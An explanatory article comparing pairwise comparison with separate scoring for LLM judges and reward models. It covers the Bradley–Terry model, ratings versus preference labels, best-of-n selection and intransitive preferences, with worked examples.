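# Pairwise comparison versus separate scoring: should a model judge two options together or score each alone?

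## Two ways to choose between options

Pairwise comparison is a way to choose among options, or rank them, by taking two at a time and recording which is better. The main alternative is to score each option on its own and then compare the scores. Both methods are older than computing. In 1927 the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone gave pairwise comparison a scientific basis as a way to measure attitudes and perceived intensities, and at the end of the 1920s the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to rank chess players from incomplete tournaments. Developers of AI systems now often face the same choice of method, because a language model can produce dozens of answers to one question and some procedure has to pick among them.

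### One choice, made both ways

A user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. The chatbot drafts two answers but will show the user only one. Answer A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Answer B gives the same explanation and adds that sunsets look red because the light has crossed more air and lost most of its blue.

A second language model, called a *judge*, can choose between the answers. It receives instructions and the material to assess, and returns a grade or a verdict. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, prints working prompts for both methods. The single-answer prompt lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as things to consider, and requires one whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The developer runs it once with answer A and once, from a clean start, with answer B, so the judge never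 receives both answers together. If the judge returns 85 for A and 88 for B, B wins. If it returns 85 for both, the developer can't use the scores to choose.

Landesberg's other prompt contains the question and both answers. The model must reply "A", "B" or "TIE", choosing a tie only if the answers are truly indistinguishable, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Since both answers share the explanation of scattering, the model only has to decide whether the sunset remark helps the user or pads the answer.

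In symbols, *separate scoring* uses a function *s* that takes one option (along with the question, which the notation here leaves out). The developer computes *s*(a) and *s*(b) and looks at the sign of the difference:

- if *s*(a) − *s*(b) > 0, choose a;
- if *s*(a) − *s*(b) < 0, choose b;
- if the difference is zero, the method has produced a tie.

Much of the literature calls scoring each option alone *pointwise* scoring. Its defining property is that option a gets the same score, *s*(a), whatever it is compared with. This *utility score* is a single number meant to represent how good the option is.

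*Direct comparison*, or *pairwise* judgement, uses a function *g*(a, b) that takes both options at once. The simplest version returns only the winner, while richer versions also return the strength of the preference. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) defines the comparison score as the log-odds that a beats b. A 50 per cent chance gives a score of zero, and a 90 per cent chance gives about 2.2. Separate scoring is the special case in which *g*(a, b) = *s*(a) − *s*(b). Any separate scorer can therefore serve as a comparison function, but many comparison functions cannot be split into two separate scores. Subtraction also guarantees that swapping a and b changes only the sign of the result, whereas a model that reads a first and b second may give a different verdict when the order changes.

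With three or more options, a model can also score the whole set together, which is called *joint* or *setwise* scoring. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) write the separate score of candidate *c* as a function of the situation and *c* alone, and the joint score as a function of the situation, *c* and the full set of candidates *C*. They describe two ways to build a joint scorer. A developer can put every candidate into one prompt, or have the network encode each candidate alone and then mix the encodings in a further layer before scoring. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a model that scores and ranks all the candidates in a single call.

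The two procedures differ in the information used to compute each score, but they are easy to confuse because both end by taking the highest score. Li and colleagues point out that turning separate scores into probabilities that sum to one does not make them joint. Each probability then depends on the other candidates, but the order of any two candidates cannot change.

### Reward models and best-of-n selection

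A judge in its plain form gets its standard from written instructions, while a *reward model* learns its standard from records of which answers people or other models preferred, or how highly they rated them. Its output is then used to select answers or to train another model. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). Other reward models keep the word-predicting layer, write a critique of the answer, and end with a grade or a verdict. These are hard to tell apart from judges, and the two terms overlap in practice.

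The most direct use of either is *best-of-n selection*, which means producing *n* candidate answers to one question and keeping the one that the judge or reward model rates best. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector keeps the first. If a judge gives all four the same top mark, the developer has to pick at random. The expected quality is then about 0.74, the average of the four, so drafting four answers gains nothing over drafting one. The result depends only on how the marks order the answers to that question, not on how high the marks are.

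Reward models are also central to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the training method behind the first version of ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. In the last step, the language model produces answers, the reward model rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that highly rated answers become more likely. Liu and colleagues also describe using reward models to filter machine-written examples before they enter a training set.

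### Labels, model and use

The words "pointwise" and "pairwise" are often confusing because writers apply them to different parts of a system. A "pairwise reward model" may be trained on pairs or take pairs as input, and these two kinds of model can be quite different. It helps to ask separately how the labels were collected, what the model takes as input, and how the developer uses the output.

Annotators can rate answers one by one or pick the better of two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that picking is easier, because a rater who doesn't know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or safer. Ratings can also hide a preference, because two answers can get the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale even when one is better, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their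 annotators rated each of two answers on several qualities, using a five-point scale, and then compared the two on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The comparison scale had no midpoint, to discourage neutral judgments, but annotators could mark both answers as invalid.

The format of a label does not show whether the rater saw one option or both. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) built a dataset on how native-sounding chatbots are in 47 language varieties. They showed raters two answers together and asked for a 1-to-5 rating of each, so the labels look like scores given to each answer alone.

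Developers can also turn two ratings into a comparison by subtracting one from the other, provided the ratings differ. They can't recover the ratings from a comparison, because "a is better" fits a 9 against an 8 as well as a 3 against a 2. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems whose builders deliberately converted numerical ratings into pairs. It describes pairing in those systems as an "algorithmic choice" that doesn't indicate what form the raw feedback took.

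**Model.** The next decision is whether the model takes one option or both as input. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) explain in *PaTaRM* that the standard reward model learns from pairs but, in use, takes a single answer and returns a single number. This is possible because training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a beats b depends only on the difference between their scores, *s*(a) − *s*(b). During training the network scores the preferred and rejected answers separately, and only the loss function combines the two scores. Lee and colleagues study a version of this arrangement for numerical ratings. One method fits each answer's score to its rating, and the other fits the difference between two scores to the difference between two ratings. Both methods produce a model that scores each answer on its own.

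A model can also read both answers together and give each a number. The prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) instructs the judge to begin by comparing two answers and to finish with "Rating A" and "Rating B", each from 1 to 9. These ratings come from a direct comparison and are not separate scores in the sense defined above, since answer A might get a 7 beside one rival and a 5 beside another.

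Comparison labels can train a judge that scores each answer alone. The clearest example is *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained four kinds of judge on one set of about 22,000 comparison labels. The researchers created the labels without annotators. For ordinary chat questions, they had a language model distort the question and answer the distorted version, then treated that answer as the worse one. For mathematics problems, they used solutions that reached the wrong result. Three of the judges read both answers together; one returns a verdict, another scores each answer, and the third does both. The fourth reads one answer and scores it from 0 to 10. To train it, the researchers split every pair into two prompts, had the judge score each answer in isolation, and rewarded it when the better answer received the higher score.

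The table sets out some of the combinations.

| Labels used in training | What the model takes in | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | One answer | A number | Regression reward model of Wang and colleagues |
| Ratings, subtracted within pairs | One answer | A number | Difference regression of Lee and colleagues |
| Comparisons | One answer | A number | Standard reward model, as Jian and colleagues describe it |
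| Comparisons | One answer | Written reasoning, then a number | Single-answer J1 judge of Whitehouse and colleagues |
| Comparisons | Both answers | Written reasoning, then a number for each | J1 judge with scores, same work |
| Comparisons | Both answers | Written reasoning, then a verdict | Main J1 judge, same work |
| None specific to the task | Both answers | A grade from 1 to 5 for each | Untrained MENLO judges of Whitehouse and colleagues |

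The choice of method also depends on how the developer will use the output. Picking one of two answers only requires knowing which is better. To rank a longer list, the developer needs verdicts that fit together into a consistent order. Separate scores provide this automatically, because if a scores above b and b above c, then a scores above c.

Pairwise comparison is less useful when an answer has to meet a pass mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) deals with a judge that must grade one student's solution against a marking scheme and a reference answer, with partial credit for incomplete reasoning. Knowing that this student did better than another would not help much, since both may have failed. Jian and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of models that need two answers as input. A developer can get around it by always comparing against a fixed reference answer, or *anchor*, but then has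 to choose the anchor well.

Separate scoring is also useful for training rewards, though for a different reason. Many current training methods generate a group of answers to each question and need a reward for each one. The image-generation system in *Think Before You Score* (2026) uses comparison labels to teach its reward model finer distinctions of quality. During training, the model then scores each image alone, which limits the computation needed for large groups. The system therefore combines pairwise labels with pointwise scoring.

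### The trade-off

Separate scoring puts every option on one scale and takes one model call per option, so ten answers need ten calls. A developer can also store a score and compare it with the score of a later answer. Direct comparison can take many more calls, because ten answers form 45 pairs, as *RewardAnything* notes. A tournament can skip most of those pairs, but direct comparison produces no score to reuse, so the model must judge every new answer against another one.

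In return, direct comparison shows the model how the options differ. Separate scoring estimates that difference by subtracting two scores, each with its own error, and the model must produce each score without information about which features distinguish the options. In the blue sky example, the two answers differ only in the remark about sunsets, and nothing in particular prompts a judge that scores answer A alone to consider sunsets.

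## Scores learned from comparisons: the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, introduced in a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, lets the standard reward model learn separate scores from comparisons. A developer who has only a record of winners and losers can use it to find the scores that best fit that record.

### From noisy scores to a probability

Suppose that each option has a fixed score. Each comparison adds some random noise to both scores, and the option with the higher total wins. Option a therefore beats option b when

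*s*(a) + noise(a) > *s*(b) + noise(b),

which rearranges to

noise(b) − noise(a) < *s*(a) − *s*(b).

So the chance that a wins is the chance that the difference between two random numbers is less than the gap between the scores. To calculate it, we have to assume a distribution for the noise.

Thurstone's version came first, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which deals with people who compare things such as handwriting specimens. He used the term "discriminal process" for whatever happens in an observer who reacts differently to two specimens. If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), the difference between two noise terms is Gaussian too, so the chance that a wins is the area under a bell curve to the left of the score gap.

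The Bradley–Terry model follows from a different distribution, the Gumbel, which is lopsided and has a longer tail on the high side. The chance that a Gumbel noise term falls below *x* is *F*(*x*) = exp(−e^(−*x*)), and its density is *f*(*x*) = e^(−*x*) exp(−e^(−*x*)). If a's total is *x*, then a wins when b's total is below *x*. Adding up over every possible *x* gives

P(a beats b) = ∫ *f*(*x* − *s*(a)) *F*(*x* − *s*(b)) d*x*.

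Substituting *t* = e^(−*x*) turns this into

e^*s*(a) ∫₀^∞ exp(−*t*(e^*s*(a) + e^*s*(b))) d*t* = e^*s*(a) / (e^*s*(a) + e^*s*(b)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^*s*(a) leaves 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(a) − *s*(b))). This is the logistic function of the score gap, usually written σ(*s*(a) − *s*(b)).

The noise can have more than one source. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula for preference labels by assuming that each annotator is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias for or against each answer, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. The same formula results if performance varies from one occasion to the next, as a chess player's does. A probability of 0.73 can therefore mean that 73 per cent of people prefer *a*, or that one person would choose *a* 73 per cent of the time. It does not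 have to mean that 73 per cent of judgements are correct, because many qualities have no objective measure to check a judgement against, as Thurstone pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws*.

### A worked example

Let A have a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0. A leads B by 1, so the chance that A beats B is σ(1), or 0.73. B beats C with the same probability. A leads C by 2, so the chance that A beats C is σ(2), or 0.88, even if nobody has compared the two. Odds give the same result. A beats B at about 2.7 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, so A beats C at about 7.4 to 1, the product of the two, which is a probability of 0.88.

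Gaussian noise gives almost the same answer. If its spread is set so that A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.73, then A beats C with probability 0.89. The two models differ more when the score gap is large. At a gap of 5, the weaker option wins about one comparison in 150 under Bradley–Terry and about one in 1,000 under the matching Gaussian model. Sun and colleagues say the logistic form is preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient.

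Both calculations assume that the noise has the same spread for every option. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example where it doesn't. People disagree more about specimen B than about A, and more about C than about B, with the spread growing by half each time. Observers judge B better than A in 71 per cent of comparisons, and C better than B equally often, but the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same percentages would make the two gaps equal, because it can't separate how much better an option is from how much people disagree about it.

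### Fitting the scores

To fit the model, a developer looks for the scores that make the recorded results most likely. In practice this means minimising a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log σ(*s*(winner) − *s*(loser)).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner's score is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 if the winner's score is behind by 2. More surprising results also produce larger corrections. The correction has a relative size of 0.12 when the winner was already 2 ahead and 0.88 when the winner was 2 behind.

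Only the gap between scores enters the loss. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because

(*s*(a) + 100) − (*s*(b) + 100) = *s*(a) − *s*(b).

The scores 2, 1 and 0 therefore fit any set of comparisons exactly as well as 102, 101 and 100. Statisticians choose between them by convention. For example, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) uses positive strengths, each equal to e raised to the score, and requires them to add up to one. When every comparison is between two answers to the same question, the arbitrary constant added to the scores can differ from question to question, which matters when a developer wants to know whether an answer is good enough.

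The basic model doesn't allow ties, although statisticians have added them in extensions since the 1960s. Perfect records are also a problem. If A has beaten B in every game and neither has played anyone else, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, so no finite pair of scores minimizes it.

### One comparison per answer

The Bradley–Terry model was originally used to rank a modest number of players who each play many games. Sun and colleagues give the modern example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from different chatbots. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, or over 26,000 per chatbot on average, which is ample for estimating 130 scores. For *N* players, the theoretical minimum number of random comparisons grows in proportion to *N* log *N*.

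Reward modelling has far less data per item. Each answer is a separate player, and annotators typically compare it with one other answer, once, so a dataset of *N* answers contains only *N*/2 comparisons. Suppose an annotator prefers the blue sky answer that mentions sunsets. If every answer had its own independent score, the developer would learn nothing from this result about any third answer and could not score a new one.

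The solution is to calculate scores from features that many answers share. Sports analysts do something similar when they estimate a new team's strength from its players and its funding. In the simplest version, which the statistician A. Springall explored in 1973, the score is a weighted sum of features, *s*(a) = *w* · φ(a), where φ(a) is the list of a's features and *w* is the list of weights. The gap between two scores is then

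*s*(a) − *s*(b) = *w* · (φ(a) − φ(b)).

Fitting the model becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Every comparison helps to estimate the same weights, even if no pair is compared twice, and the weights also apply to answers that nobody has compared.

Neural networks extend this idea by learning a more flexible function from features to scores. An early example is RankNet, which Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2005 to rank search results. It scored each document separately, and the training loss applied the logistic function to the difference between two documents' scores. Current reward models do the same with features from a language model, which represents each question and answer as a long list of numbers called an *embedding*.

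Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss converges on the true score differences, given enough comparisons and a true score that varies smoothly with the embedding. Their error bound gets worse for pairs with a nearly certain winner, because when the chance of winning is close to 100 per cent, a small error in the estimated probability corresponds to a large error in the estimated score difference.

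### Order consistency and the win/lose classifier

Many uses of a reward model, including best-of-n selection, need the right order of answers but not the right probabilities. Sun and colleagues call this requirement *order consistency*, meaning that the learned scores must put any two answers in the same order as the true scores. The true order is hidden, but a model that matches the labels of reliable annotators will mostly match the true order too. If the model matches 99 per cent of the labels and 94 per cent of the labels are correct, the model must be right on at least 93 per cent of pairs.

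This weaker requirement allows a simpler method. The developer splits up every pair, labels the preferred answer "win" and the other "lose", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one answer. The classifier's log-odds of a win serve as the score. This score estimates how often an answer would beat a random opponent, while Bradley–Terry models the chance of beating a particular opponent. Splitting the pairs loses information, since a good answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a poor answer that lost to a mediocre one, but it lets the developer use any standard classification software.

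Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They generated answers with six language models, using prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. To label each comparison, they scored both answers with an existing reward model, and a simulated annotator chose the higher-scoring one with a probability that rose with the gap between the scores. They varied the number of training comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5 to 38 per cent. To test each trained scorer, they had it pick the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, then scored its pick with the original reward model.

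The win/lose classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models and got worse more slowly as label noise increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. All the scorers were small models trained on fixed embeddings, so the results may not carry over to reward models made by retraining the whole language model.

The researchers also tried comparing answers to different questions. Two answers from the same language model to the same question are often close in quality, which makes wrong labels more likely. Under one set of assumptions about annotators and answers, only 67.5 per cent of labels would be correct, but increasing the variance of answer quality tenfold would raise this to 84.3 per cent. Answers to different questions tend to differ more in quality, and in the experiments, training on these pairs produced better reward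 models.

In a further test, the researchers scored ten answers to each prompt and built one dataset from the two middle-ranked answers and another from the best and the worst. Cross-question comparisons helped greatly with the first dataset, where the paired answers were similar, and made little difference with the second, where they were far apart. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that the paired answers in ordinary preference datasets are also too similar.

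The simulation favours this method because its annotators find a gap of a given size equally easy to see whether or not the two answers respond to the same question. A person may find it much harder to compare an explanation of the sky with a recipe for soup than to compare two explanations of the sky.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Developers also have to decide whether to collect comparisons or train on ratings instead. Wang and colleagues could test this because their annotators had both rated and compared the same answers. The two kinds of label largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But in 45.5 per cent of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

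The researchers removed about 10 per cent of tasks because annotators disagreed too widely and another 22 per cent because the average preference rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. They then trained several models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Method | Labels used | RewardBench score |
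|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | Ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | Winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | Winner and strength | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | Winner and strength | 92.7 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, starting from the regression model | Ratings, winner and strength | 93.7 |
| Direct comparison, best version | Winner only | 90.0 |

The margin and scaled versions use the annotators' strength of preference, *m*, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The margin version subtracts *m* from the score gap inside the loss, giving −log σ(*s*(winner) − *s*(loser) − *m*), so stronger preferences require a larger gap. The scaled version multiplies the whole loss by *m*, which has the same effect as repeating the strong preferences in the dataset. Scaling removed most of the difference between plain Bradley–Terry and regression. Combining ratings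 and comparisons worked best, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between them matters less than using all the information in the labels.

The best direct-comparison model, in the last row, was trained only to name the winner. A version also trained to write out the annotators' reasons scored 88.1. Wang and colleagues suspect that direct comparison is harder because the model has to assess both answers and then compare them. Their experiment can't isolate that cause, since the comparison models generated text while the scorers had a dedicated output layer for a number. The training set was also small, but the result is still a counterexample to the idea that seeing both answers always helps.

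### When the data don't fit the model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one score per option can account for every pairwise probability. This is a strong assumption, and it can fail even when the preferences contain no cycle and one option is clearly the favourite. Suppose people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 73 per cent of the time, and A over C only 60 per cent of the time. No three scores fit these results, because the first two imply that people would choose A over C 88 per cent of the time.

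Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases finds the set of Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. In the example, with equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted probabilities are about 0.61 for A over B, 0.61 for B over C and 0.72 for A over C. All three are wrong, though the order is right. If the dataset contained very few comparisons of A with C, the fit would move towards 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. The choice of which pairs to compare therefore affects the scores, even with unlimited data.

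Pukdee and colleagues checked this with artificial data on 16 items. They started with preferences that fit the model exactly, then altered them so that they no longer fit but the model's closest approximation stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered data.

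They also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a good fit. For each question, the winning answer must come from one source and the losing answer must come independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. An answer three times as common among winners as among losers gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1. A developer can arrange this by generating good answers with one system and bad answers with another. The fit would be exact, but answers would score higher for any feature more common in the first system's output, including bullet points.

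Two answers are not independent when someone creates the winning one by editing the losing one. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit, though the model can still represent the preferences in some datasets without independence.

With limited data, two other properties matter. One is the *margin*, or how far apart the true scores are. If the margin is wide, the estimated scores can be somewhat wrong and still put the answers in the right order. The other is *connectivity*, which is low when two scoring functions could agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree about the answers the developer wants to score.

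To test whether these properties matter in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple scorers on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chatbot comparisons. Two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, concentrate on safety and had low connectivity to the test set. Scorers trained on them reached 74.0 and 74.8 per cent accuracy, respectively. SHP had the highest connectivity, and its scorer reached 78.4 per cent despite smaller margins. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2 per cent, as expected when the training and test data come from the same collection. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

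### A distribution over grades

A Bradley–Terry reward model outputs one number per answer and assumes the same noise around every answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes that assumption by training a language model to output a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. The model still reads one answer at a time. Its grade probabilities are the ones it assigns to the nine digits as its next word, rescaled to add up to one.

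Training then maximises the chance that a grade drawn for the preferred answer is higher than a grade drawn for the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer has a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and a 40 per cent chance of an 8, while the rejected answer is equally likely to get a 6 or a 7. The preferred answer always wins if it gets an 8 and wins half the time if it gets a 7, so its chance of winning is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The other 0.3 is the chance of a tie, which counts as a failure in the loss. When the model is in use, an answer's score is its average grade, which is 7.4 for the preferred answer and 6.5 for the rejected one.

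The spread of the grades can show how uncertain the model is, and two peaks can represent annotators who disagree. The continuous version of this method becomes Bradley–Terry when every answer's score follows a Gumbel distribution of the same shape.

Replacing the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss in the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered results by 1.1 to 2.1 per cent across the benchmarks. The advantage was less consistent on a role-playing dataset. There the new method chose the better answer of a pair 74.4 per cent of the time when trained on mixed data, compared with 73.8 per cent for plain Bradley–Terry and 75.3 per cent for Bradley–Terry with a margin. Adding labels that marked each answer as good, normal or bad raised the new method's accuracy to 75.8 per cent.

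## What separate scores cannot express

With win rates of 73, 73 and 60 per cent, the Bradley–Terry model gets the probabilities wrong but can still put the three options in the right order. For some other choices, no set of separate scores gives the right order, however much data the developer has.

### A fixed order

A separate score doesn't depend on the other options, so if *s*(a) is greater than *s*(b), a ranks above b whatever else is available.

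This rules out some simple tasks, such as choosing the median (the middle value) of three numbers. The median of {2, 5, 8} is 5, so 5 must score higher than 2, but the median of {2, 5, 1} is 2, so 2 must score higher than 5. A number scored alone gets the same score in both sets, so taking the highest score can't work. A developer could instead score each number by its size and pick the middle score.

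Comparing 2 with 5 doesn't help either if the model receives only those two numbers, because the right verdict depends on the third. The model needs the whole set, as in joint scoring. The same problem comes up when a developer wants the answer that agrees best with the other candidates, or a second answer that doesn't repeat the first.

Separate scores also can't produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A cycle of any length would require a chain of inequalities that ends in *s*(A) > *s*(A).

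Preferences without cycles of this kind are *transitive*: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) points out that the argument also works in reverse: if someone's choices among a finite list of options are transitive, some set of scores reproduces them. Each option's score can be the number of options it beats. If A beats B, A also beats everything B beats, plus B itself, so A has the higher score.

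### Transitivity when choices are noisy

People and models don't always repeat their choices, so researchers also define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. There are three common conditions on how often A must then beat C:

- *weak stochastic transitivity*: at least half the time;
- *moderate stochastic transitivity*: at least as often as the smaller of the other two probabilities;
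- *strong stochastic transitivity*: at least as often as the larger of the two.

Preferences that meet the strong condition also meet the other two. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that any model in which the probability depends only on the gap between two scores, and rises with it, meets the strong condition. The example with 73, 73 and 60 per cent meets only the weak condition.

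These guarantees assume that the noise is the same for every option. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give a well-known counterexample, the four Efron dice:

| Die | Faces | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |

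Die A beats die B two times in three, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A at the same rate. Each die keeps the same faces whichever die it is rolled against, so the grade probabilities in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* could produce a cycle too. Using the average grade as the score removes the cycle. In a cycle of this type with three options, at least one of the wins must have a probability of 62 per cent or less, and with any number of options at least one must be below 75 per cent.

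### Tversky's additive difference model

Tversky wanted to know what kind of decision process leads to cycles. He considered options that have several attributes, such as job applicants who differ in intelligence and experience. One way to choose is to add up each applicant's attributes and compare the totals, which is separate scoring. Another is to go through the attributes one at a time, judge how big an advantage each difference gives, and add up the advantages. In this *additive difference model*, x beats y when

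φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + … > 0,

where x₁ is the value of x on the first attribute and the function φ₁ converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage. Each φ increases with the difference and changes sign when the options swap places.

If every φ is linear, meaning it just multiplies the difference by a weight, the sum equals a weighted total for x minus a weighted total for y. The person may still be comparing attribute by attribute, but scoring each option separately would give the same choices.

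Pairwise preferences can form a cycle when the judge gives small differences disproportionately little weight. Suppose a judge rates three answers for accuracy and clarity, and A gets (3, 1), B gets (2, 2) and C gets (1, 3). The judge gives priority to accuracy, so an accuracy gap of 2 decides the comparison, but it ignores a gap of 1 because ratings that close could easily be wrong.

- A against B: the accuracy gap is 1, so the judge ignores it and picks B, the clearer answer.
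- B against C: the accuracy gap is again 1, so the judge picks C.
- A against C: the accuracy gap is 2, so the judge picks A.

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Any set of separate scores must get at least one of these pairs wrong.

Cycles can arise even when the judge discards no information. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the additive difference model is transitive only if every φ is linear. For example, let each φ cube the difference, so that one large advantage counts for more than several small ones. Take x = (3, 1, 0), y = (0, 3, 2) and z = (2, 0, 4). The differences between x and y are 3, −2 and −2, and their cubes add up to 27 − 8 − 8 = 11, so x beats y. The cubes for y against z also add up to 11, so y beats z. For z against x they add up to −1 − 1 + 64 = 62, so z beats x, which completes the cycle.

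With two attributes the condition is looser. The two functions can be curved as long as they are the same up to a change of unit. For instance, cubing both differences creates no cycles, because δ₁³ + δ₂³ is positive exactly when δ₁ + δ₂ is positive. The theorem covers all the values the attributes could take, so functions that violate the condition guarantee a cycle somewhere, but not necessarily among the options a developer has.

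### Votes among consistent people

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three answers as follows:

- first annotator: A, B, C;
- second annotator: B, C, A;
- third annotator: C, A, B.

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This cycle is called the *Condorcet paradox*, although Ramon Llull described the problem in the thirteenth century in his work on church elections. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) notes that one person who judges by several criteria can have the same cycle of preferences, with the criteria taking the place of the voters.

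Scores can't represent this vote. Each answer has one first place, one second place and one third place, so the fair result is a three-way tie, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the labels gives every pair a probability of one half. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, describe an even worse case using rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another always paper and the third always scissors, every result is certain, but the fitted model still gives each player a one-half chance of winning. If rock plays scissors more often than the other pairs play, the model ranks rock first.

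The strength of a majority cycle depends on how the developer collects the labels. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, the three win rates in a three-option cycle can average at most two thirds, because a consistent annotator can agree with only two of the three preferences. If a panel votes on every pair, each win in the cycle can be almost certain. Makhijani and Ugander apply majority voting to attributes in a model that gives each option three scores, one per attribute, and picks the option that wins on at least two. Options with scores of (1, 3, −1), (−1, 1, 3) and (3, −1, 1) form a cycle in which each winner leads by 2 on two attributes and trails by 4 on the third. Multiplying all the scores by a large number makes every win almost certain.

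### Representing cycles with one embedding per option

A model that reads both options together can represent any of these patterns, but it needs a separate call for every pair. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids this by having a language model read each answer once and convert it into a short list of numbers. A fixed formula then combines the lists for any two answers. With two numbers per answer, (x, y), the formula is

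*g*(a, b) = x_a y_b − y_a x_b.

Swapping a and b changes the sign of the result, so the order of the answers can't affect the verdict. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes x_a − x_b, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Three answers spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle, for example with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The formula then gives 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so each win has a probability of 70 per cent. Longer lists can represent more complicated patterns, and a long enough list can reproduce any table of comparisons. Ten answers need ten runs of the language model and some quick arithmetic. However, the model still reads each answer alone, so it has no more opportunity than a separate scorer to notice how two answers differ.

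The first published results came from language models that were small for their time. The tests used four datasets built from UltraFeedback, with preferences that run in a circle, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness and helpfulness over honesty. The General Preference Model predicted 100 per cent of the comparisons correctly, against 50.0 to 62.9 per cent for Bradley–Terry models. The gap is unsurprising, since a model that scores each option separately can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right.

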